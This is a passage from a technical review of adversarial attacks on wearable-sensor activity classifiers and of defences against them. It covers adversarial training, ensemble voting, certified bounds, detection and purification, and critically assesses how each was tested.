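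In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested the frequency explanation on 128 single-channel datasets. Their basic attack, SWAP, is designed to exchange the probabilities of the two most likely labels. They added a penalty on low frequencies and compared the results on five networks. The distance in the table is the average L2 size of successful perturbations.

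| Network | Success, SWAP | Success with penalty | Distance, SWAP | Distance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 73.6% | 73.8% | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| LSTM-FCN | 72.6% | 72.9% | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| MACNN | 58.0% | 59.4% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 90.7% | 90.8% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| TS2V | 65.1% | 65.3% | 1.36 | 0.86 |

The frequency penalty made the perturbations 30% to 44% smaller and hardly affected the success rates. Penalising any frequency tends to shrink a perturbation, so an ordinary penalty on L2 size is a better comparison. The L2 penalty produced larger perturbations than the frequency penalty on three of the networks. On MACNN and TS2V it produced smaller ones, but the success rates fell to 40.2% and 44.1%. High-frequency changes therefore seem more efficient. However, the datasets have different sampling rates, so the results do not show which frequencies matter for body motion.

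Image research only partly supports this explanation. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that many attacks distort high frequencies more, and that robust models usually rely on them less. It also proves that changes to high-frequency components measure as smaller when size is the sum of absolute changes, so attacks may favor high frequencies partly because of how researchers measure size. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that adversarially trained models rely very little on high frequencies, but that models with equally low reliance varied widely in robustness. Low reliance on high frequencies may therefore be necessary for the best robustness, but it does not guarantee it.

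The smoothed attacks on heart recordings succeeded, so classifiers can be vulnerable to slow perturbations as well as fast ones.

Vulnerability also depends on whether the attacker alters the signal before or after it is filtered. The recordings in UCI HAR and MHEALTH were filtered to remove noise. They contain very little signal at the frequencies the filter removed, so training does little to control how a network responds to those frequencies. Attackers who control the stored data can exploit this by adding a perturbation at those frequencies, but the filter would remove the same perturbation if it entered at the sensor.

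### Network design

Short filters cover only a brief part of a movement. At 50 Hz, a filter three time steps long covers 0.06 seconds, and one with 31 steps covers 0.62 seconds, more than one walking step. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) tested these two lengths on images, using the same training schedule. Replacing 31 × 31 filters with 3 × 3 filters made the network markedly less robust. An ordinary ResNet, which has small filters, was highly susceptible to high-frequency noise, while a Transformer was less robust to low-frequency noise. Networks trained on sensor data may behave differently, since a sensor window has only one time axis and much less data than an image.

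Evidence conflicts on whether recurrent or convolutional networks are more vulnerable. The query attacks described earlier and white-box PGD were both less effective against recurrent networks. But *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found recurrent networks highly susceptible and another that found fully convolutional ones highly vulnerable. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, LSTM-FCN, which combines both designs, was about as easy to fool as the convolutional Inception network. ResNet18 was the easiest to fool, as attacks on it had the highest success rate and the smallest perturbations.

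How architectures rank in resistance to attack probably depends on the data. Kocal and colleagues recorded how 14 architectures performed under seven attacks, then built a system that matches new data to the most similar known dataset and picks a network on that basis. Such a system is useful only if the most resistant architecture varies between datasets.

Transformers may be a worse choice for wearables. *Transformer-Based Approaches for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2024) reports that they are more susceptible to adversarial attacks, especially designs without convolutional or recurrent layers. Those layers build in the assumption that neighbouring readings are related, which a pure Transformer has to learn from the data.

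Preprocessing can also create differences unrelated to the learned patterns. The CERN classifier normalises each window and also pads short windows with zeros to 630 time steps. An attack on the processed input can change these zeros, which no sensor recorded, and this makes the network look more vulnerable than it is.

### Training data and pre-training

Small datasets give a network little information about which patterns hold for other people and devices. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian and Liu, 2026) lists scarce labels, differing sensors and weak generalisation among the main limits of current models. Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend large, realistic datasets for security as well, because attacks transferred less well to models trained on the 16,434 windows of Daily Log than to models trained on the smaller UCI HAR and MHEALTH datasets.

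That comparison mixes several factors. Daily Log has the most windows but only seven people, compared with 30 in UCI HAR, and its recordings are unfiltered and from everyday life. Weak transfer also does not mean that a model is robust. The larger dataset made the Daily Log model different from the others but no harder to attack directly. When the attacker had full access and ε was 0.1, BIM fooled it 91.92% of the time, compared with 86.91% for the UCI HAR model.

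Foundation models are meant to overcome the shortage of labels through self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, for example by filling in missing parts. This training does not necessarily make them harder to fool. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) compared versions of the same network that recognise human actions in video. The self-supervised versions were more accurate on normal videos, but attacks affected them more. However, TS2V in the table above appears to be TS2Vec, a self-supervised method for time series, and fooling it took larger perturbations than fooling any of the other four networks.

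Results from EEG models give little reason to expect that size alone makes a classifier robust. Širca and colleagues compared foundation models of up to 69 million parameters with EEGNet, which has about 3,400. The best foundation model had an average balanced accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 64.7% for EEGNet, and no model was best under every kind of disturbance. The tests used noise and missing channels, so they do not measure resistance to adversarial attacks.

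Publicly releasing a model adds another risk, because it gives attackers the substitute model they would otherwise have to build. *SW-ProxyCE* still worked when its labelled examples came from one person in a different dataset, recorded with different equipment. On the imagined-movement task, it reduced balanced accuracy by an average of 16.7 points.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

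The explanations predict different results when researchers change one property of a classifier and hold the others constant.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs | adding channels lowers the ε an attacker needs, even at equal accuracy | the required ε stays the same |
| Reliance on a few channels | spreading reliance weakens attacks through one device | such attacks work just as well |
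| Shared fragile patterns | perturbations contain patterns that help to classify unaltered data | a network trained on them does no better than guessing |
| High-frequency detail | fast perturbations fool more windows than slow ones of equal L2 size | both work equally well |
| Network design | changing only the filter length changes the required ε | the required ε stays the same |

Researchers could separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of redundancy by training the same network on three versions of PAMAP2: one with a single accelerometer, one with three copies of it with slight independent noise, and one with an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. The last two versions have the same number of input values, so if only that number matters, attacks on both should need a smaller ε than attacks on the first. If redundancy cancels the effect, attacks on the copied version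 should need about the same ε as attacks on the single accelerometer. The comparison should use windows on which the networks are equally confident, because extra sensors can also move a window further from the decision boundary.

Image researchers have a direct test for fragile patterns that could be applied to sensors. Researchers would alter windows of walking until a network labels them "sitting", do the same for other pairs of activities, and train a new network on the altered windows with those wrong labels. If the new network then recognises sitting in unaltered windows, the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the real activity. If it fails, the attack probably exploited changes that never occur in natural signals.

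*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), a study from image research, divides spatial frequencies into bands, measures how far each network's reliance on them differs from a baseline, and tests whether the differences predict gains in robustness. The design also suits sensor data, where a study could use bands of 0–3, 3–6, 6–12 and 12–25 Hz and add the perturbations both before and after the noise filter.

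Isolating the effect of pre-training requires comparing models with the same architecture. *HeteroWear* (2026) compares a wearable model pre-trained on eight datasets with randomly missing sensors to the same architecture trained from scratch. Attacking both versions with full access to their gradients would show whether pre-training changes the ε required for a successful attack. Because the model treats a missing sensor as normal input, researchers could also compare the effects of omitting a device, setting its readings to zero and falsifying them, all in the same network.

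## Defences and how they were tested

Adversarial training is the most common defence against adversarial examples. Engineers alter the training windows with an attack such as PGD, keep the correct labels, and train the network on the result. In its full form, the method solves two problems at once:

min_w average of [ max_δ J(F_w(X + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the network's parameters w to lower the loss on those perturbed windows.

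A defence tested only against attacks computed for an undefended network usually looks stronger than it is. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. For adversarial training, this means computing a new attack on the retrained network. If the defence adds a filter, a detector or a vote, the attack must account for it.

### What adversarial training costs

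Belkhouja and Doppa retrained their WISDM classifier on FGSM and PGD examples, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. They attribute the drop to wrong labels, because a small change can make a sitting window look like standing while its training label stays "sitting".

On PAMAP2, the retrained classifier was about 70% accurate without an attack and 72% accurate when the attacker could alter 35% of the channels. Retraining therefore made the attacks much less harmful, but it also greatly reduced accuracy on normal data.

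Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean data so much. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, Han (2025) trained a convolutional network on 128 single-channel datasets. Adversarial training with PGD lowered the network's average accuracy on clean data by only 1.6 percentage points, from 82.3% to 80.7%, and raised its accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 53.8%. The large drop on WISDM may therefore reflect the range of ε or the details of training as much as wrong labels. The greater drawback in Han's experiment was that adversarial training took 22 times as long as ordinary training.

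The effect of adversarial training also depends on the examples used. When Belkhouja and Doppa trained on TSA-STAT examples, which limit changes to a window's summary statistics, one CNN's clean accuracy rose from 90% to 97% on Synthetic Control, and another's rose from 83% to 96% on Chlorine Concentration. But training on one kind of example may not protect against another, since TSA-STAT attacks succeeded against CNNs adversarially trained on other kinds.

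### Training with a time-series distance

If the trouble is that L2 and L∞ distances misjudge which signals are similar, engineers can use a different distance during training. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, do this with a method called RO-TS. It replaces the fixed limit on δ with a penalty:

min_w average of [ max_δ ( J(F_w(X + δ), y) − λ · D(X, X + δ) ) ]

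The inner step now gives up λ units of loss for every unit of distance D. The distance comes from the global alignment kernel, which compares two series under every permitted alignment π:

D = −ν · log Σ_π exp(−d_π ÷ ν)

Here d_π is the distance between the two series under one alignment. Dynamic time warping (DTW) uses only the smallest of these distances, while this formula combines them all, which makes it smooth enough for gradient methods. If there were only two alignments, with distances of 1 and 2, DTW would give 1. The kernel distance would be 0.69 when ν is 1 and almost exactly 1 when ν is 0.1, so a small ν makes it behave like DTW.

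RO-TS samples a fixed number of alignments at each training step instead of computing them all, and keeps a running average, so computation grows in proportion to the window length rather than its square. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate shrinks as training converges.

The RO-TS paper reports that its method produced more robust networks than earlier forms of adversarial training, and that the kernel distance suited time series better than L2 distance. However, the kernel distance probably tolerates changes in pace, as DTW does, so training may make the network ignore pace even where pace determines the label. A thorough adaptive test would attack the finished network under several distance limits, including ones RO-TS did not use in training.

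### Random changes to the input

Han proposes an alternative to adversarial training that requires less computation. Five copies of a network each have an extra layer that alters the input in a different way: adding noise to random readings, adding Gaussian noise to all readings, setting random readings to zero, setting whole segments to zero, or smoothing the series. A sixth copy receives the series unchanged. The defence averages the six outputs.

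The table shows the accuracy of the convolutional network, with perturbations limited to 0.1 per value.

| | No defence | Adversarial training | Six-network average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| CW | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Training time | 1× | 22× | 6.5× |

The average beat adversarial training on five of the six attacks tested and was also more accurate on clean data. All six attacks were white-box, and Han leaves black-box attacks to future work.

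Han argues on theoretical grounds that a perturbation computed under one random change will not line up with the network's gradient under the next. An adaptive attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random changes before taking a step, a method called expectation over transformation. Han reports no such attack. The iterative attacks may have averaged gradients to some extent by accident, because they took many small steps, but Han does not say whether they used the gradients of all six networks together.

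### Voting over random channels

Retraining is sometimes impossible, for example when privacy rules keep the training data out of reach. For such cases Belkhouja and Doppa designed DEED (Dynamic Ensembles for Error Detection), which leaves the classifier as it is and works as follows:

1. Classify the full window.
2. Choose K channels at random, favouring the critical channels, and set the others to zero.
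3. Classify the reduced window.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 30 times in the main tests, and take the most common label.
5. Raise an alarm if this label differs from the one for the full window.

Suppose the classifier labels the full window "sitting", but 19 of the 30 reduced windows come out as "walking". DEED then raises an alarm, and the system can use "walking" as the corrected label.

The table shows how DEED performed as the attacker gained access to more channels. "Correct alarms" is the share of alarms that pointed to a real error.

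| Accessible channels | Correct alarms, PAMAP2 | Correct alarms, Opportunity | Correct votes, PAMAP2 | Correct votes, Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.8% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 82% | 88% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 30% | 78.6% | 82.5% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| 35% | 61% | 62.5% | 87.4% | 87.8% |

At 35% on PAMAP2, about four in ten alarms were false. This figure does not measure how many attacks DEED missed, but false alarms and missed attacks both require a wrong vote, so together they can affect at most 12.6% of windows.

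Belkhouja and Doppa compare these votes with the roughly 70% accuracy of adversarial training on PAMAP2. The comparison probably gives DEED an advantage, because their tests count only windows that the original classifier labelled correctly. DEED uses that classifier, so it starts close to 100% accuracy. Adversarial training produces a different classifier, which may mislabel some of those windows even without an attack.

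On a Samsung Galaxy S10 phone, DEED took 15 to 17 times as long as a single classification. That test used 20 reduced windows instead of 30, so the version in the table would take longer. Skipping the calculations for zeroed channels could reduce the time.

A more serious problem is the choice of K. Belkhouja and Doppa set it slightly above the number of channels under attack, which a real defender would not know. The choice has a large effect on what the vote sees. If DEED picked channels evenly, the chance that a reduced PAMAP2 window contained no altered channel would be:

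| Altered channels (of 36) | K | Chance of an untouched subset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 53% |
| 7 | 8 | 14% |
| 13 | 14 | 0.02% |

With 13 altered channels, almost every vote includes some of the attacker's readings. DEED also favours critical channels, which an attacker would most like to alter. The vote can still succeed because the attacker fitted the perturbation to the full window, and it may lose its effect when some channels are missing.

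An adaptive attacker would remove that advantage by fitting the perturbation to the reduced windows as well. On a substitute model, the attacker could average the gradients over M random subsets:

g = (1/M) Σ ∇J(F(Bₘ ∘ X), t)

where Bₘ keeps the chosen channels and zeroes the rest, and t is a wrong label. Stepping against g makes t more likely in many subsets at once. The attacker needs a single target label, because DEED stays silent only if the vote and the full window agree. This makes the attack harder than an ordinary untargeted one, but it requires no extra queries. Belkhouja and Doppa report no attack aimed at the vote, so their results show how DEED handles attackers who do not know about it.

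### Certified bounds

A certified bound covers every possible change up to a stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The usual method is randomised smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a window, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. As *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains, no change with an L2 size below

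R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee applies to the whole smoothing procedure, not to the network on its own, and it holds at the confidence level used to estimate p.

Certified bounds are reliable but often small. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, for example, the bound is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. An FGSM perturbation of 0.1 on all 384 values of a three-channel window has an L2 norm of 1.96, more than eight times as large.

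Researchers have adapted smoothing to time series. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) combines it with an ensemble to improve its performance. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) tests a version for Wasserstein distance, which measures how far parts of one signal have to move to turn it into another.

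Belkhouja and Doppa derive a bound on the change in each channel's mean. They classify up to 5,000 copies of a window with noise that averages zero, and as many with noise that has a different average, μ, in each channel. If the two sets have different winning labels, the window gets no certificate. Otherwise, unless every copy with shifted noise gets the same label, the largest permitted change δ comes from

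δ² = max_α (2 ÷ αS) · (−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2(½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α))))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common labels under the shifted noise, S is the sum of the entries in the noise's covariance matrix, and α sets how the formula measures the difference between two distributions. The logarithm gives the smallest difference that could change the winning label. An offset too small to create that difference cannot change it.

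On WISDM, 83% of test windows counted as robust at a bound of zero, and about 28% had a bound of 1 or more. Adding TSA-STAT examples to the training data raised the share of robust HAPT windows by about 20% at a bound of zero and 10% at a bound of 1.

Belkhouja and Doppa write that the label is safe for any altered window whose channel means change by no more than δ. This cannot be right, because an attacker could add a constant to each channel of a sitting recording so that its means matched those of a walking window. With no difference in the means, the certificate would guarantee the label "walking" for a recording of someone sitting.

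The argument in their proof supports the narrower claim that adding a constant offset to each channel does not change the most common label under noise. This is still useful because a tilted phone, a badly calibrated sensor or sound that causes a steady false reading can produce such an offset. The guarantee does not cover perturbations that vary over time, which include almost every attack in the experiments on sensor classifiers.

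The size of the bound is also doubtful. The difference between two Gaussian distributions depends on the inverse of their covariance matrix, but the published proof uses the matrix itself. As a result, the published bound δ falls as noise increases, whereas in the standard formula for R a larger σ raises the bound if p stays the same. For a single channel with a noise variance of 0.1, using the inverse would reduce a bound of 1 to 0.1.

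### Detecting the attack and changing the model

ReLATE+, which Kocal and colleagues published in August 2025, combines a detector with their system for choosing a resistant network. The detector measures the frequencies in each window with a Fourier transform, which covers the whole window, and a wavelet transform, which also locates them in time. Each method flags windows that differ too much from clean training data, and ReLATE+ uses the higher of the two shares of flagged windows. It treats a dataset as clean if this share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked in between.

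If ReLATE+ finds an attack, it assigns the attack to one of two broad groups, which it did correctly about 89% of the time. It then applies attacks from that group to stored datasets and finds the dataset that most resembles the new data. Finally, it trains the three networks that resisted best on that dataset and keeps the best one.

Kocal and colleagues tested the system on six multichannel datasets, including UWave, with seven attacks. The detector recognised 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets, and both misses involved DeepFool, which makes very small changes. The detector caught the label-only boundary attack on all six datasets, which is the most relevant result for black-box attacks.

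The detector was less reliable on clean data. It misclassified one of the six clean datasets, BasicMotions, as attacked because the Fourier method flagged every window. Yet in the tests with partial attacks, the same method flagged none of the BasicMotions data, even in the clean segments. The published results do not explain the difference.

Smaller perturbations were harder to detect. When ε fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the average detection rate for four gradient attacks dropped from 82–84% to 53–58% with the Fourier method, and from 90–93% to 43–45% with wavelets.

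Under full attack, the selected network's average attack success rate was only 1.9 percentage points higher than the best of the 14 architectures' and 16.3 points lower than a randomly chosen one's. But choosing the best available network does not make it robust, since the attacks still succeeded 42.9% of the time on UWave.

These tests used the same seven attacks that ReLATE+ used to build its database, and Kocal and colleagues report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid the frequencies that the detector monitors, or attack less often. If the detector flags 5% of clean windows, an attacker could alter 8% of all windows and keep the share flagged just below 13%, even if the detector flagged every altered window. *INTARG* (2026) describes a selective attack of this kind on forecasting models. The attack acts only when the model's confidence is high, and it was harder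 to detect than a baseline attack.

*Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) presents another detector, which examines how often a signal returns to similar values. It is trained on clean signals and flags unusual patterns as attacks. On 85 single-channel datasets, it outperformed the previous best method and was 3.65 times faster on average. The tests used FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD, none of which is designed to evade a detector.

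### Purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before it can affect the label. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *On the Effects of Filtering Methods on Adversarial Timeseries Data*, tested four simple filters on five single-channel datasets. A filter can remove jitter, but an attacker can prepare for filtering by making the perturbation smooth, as in the smoothed attack on heart recordings.

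Abdu-Aguye (2025), in *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification*, developed a purifier called FeMPure that repairs the classifier's internal features instead of the signal. Time series lack the local smoothness that helps to restore images, so FeMPure relies on redundancy among these features. A small wavelet-based network uses it to correct the distortions an attack causes.

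FeMPure outperformed several other defences, including adversarial training, against attackers who knew about it as well as those who did not. This is stronger evidence than the tests of DEED and ReLATE+ provide. The same dissertation proposes changes to the classifier's architecture that improved robustness without training on adversarial examples, even against attackers who could send no queries.

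Recent work on purification often uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic data in many small steps. *INTARG* cites a diffusion purifier that Chen and colleagues designed for real-time event classification in power systems. Speed would matter on a wearable too, since a purifier that takes longer than 1.28 seconds per window would fall behind a classifier that produces a label every 1.28 seconds.

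According to *TARO* (2026), recent evaluations on images found that purifiers with random steps could look much more robust than they were if the attack did not compute gradients through the purifier or allow for its randomness. *TARO* reports that its own diffusion method improved on earlier purifiers under adaptive L∞-bounded attacks, but the method was tested on images, not sensor signals.

### Query limits and cross-checks between sensors

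Limiting queries does not stop attacks that need none, such as Belkhouja and Doppa's TSA-STAT. A service can also change what it returns as a defence, and *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (2024) pairs a score-based attack with a post-processing defence.

Cross-checks between sensors are meant to stop attackers who control only one device. A system could predict the ankle readings from the wrist and chest readings and raise an alarm if the reported ones differ too much. The threshold would have to allow for ordinary movements in which the limbs act independently, such as waving while standing still. To pass the check, an attacker would have to make the false ankle readings consistent with movements they cannot see. They could estimate those movements from the true ankle readings, as the attack through the ankle device did during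 training, so the check would be weakest for activities in which the ankle readings reveal what the rest of the body is doing.
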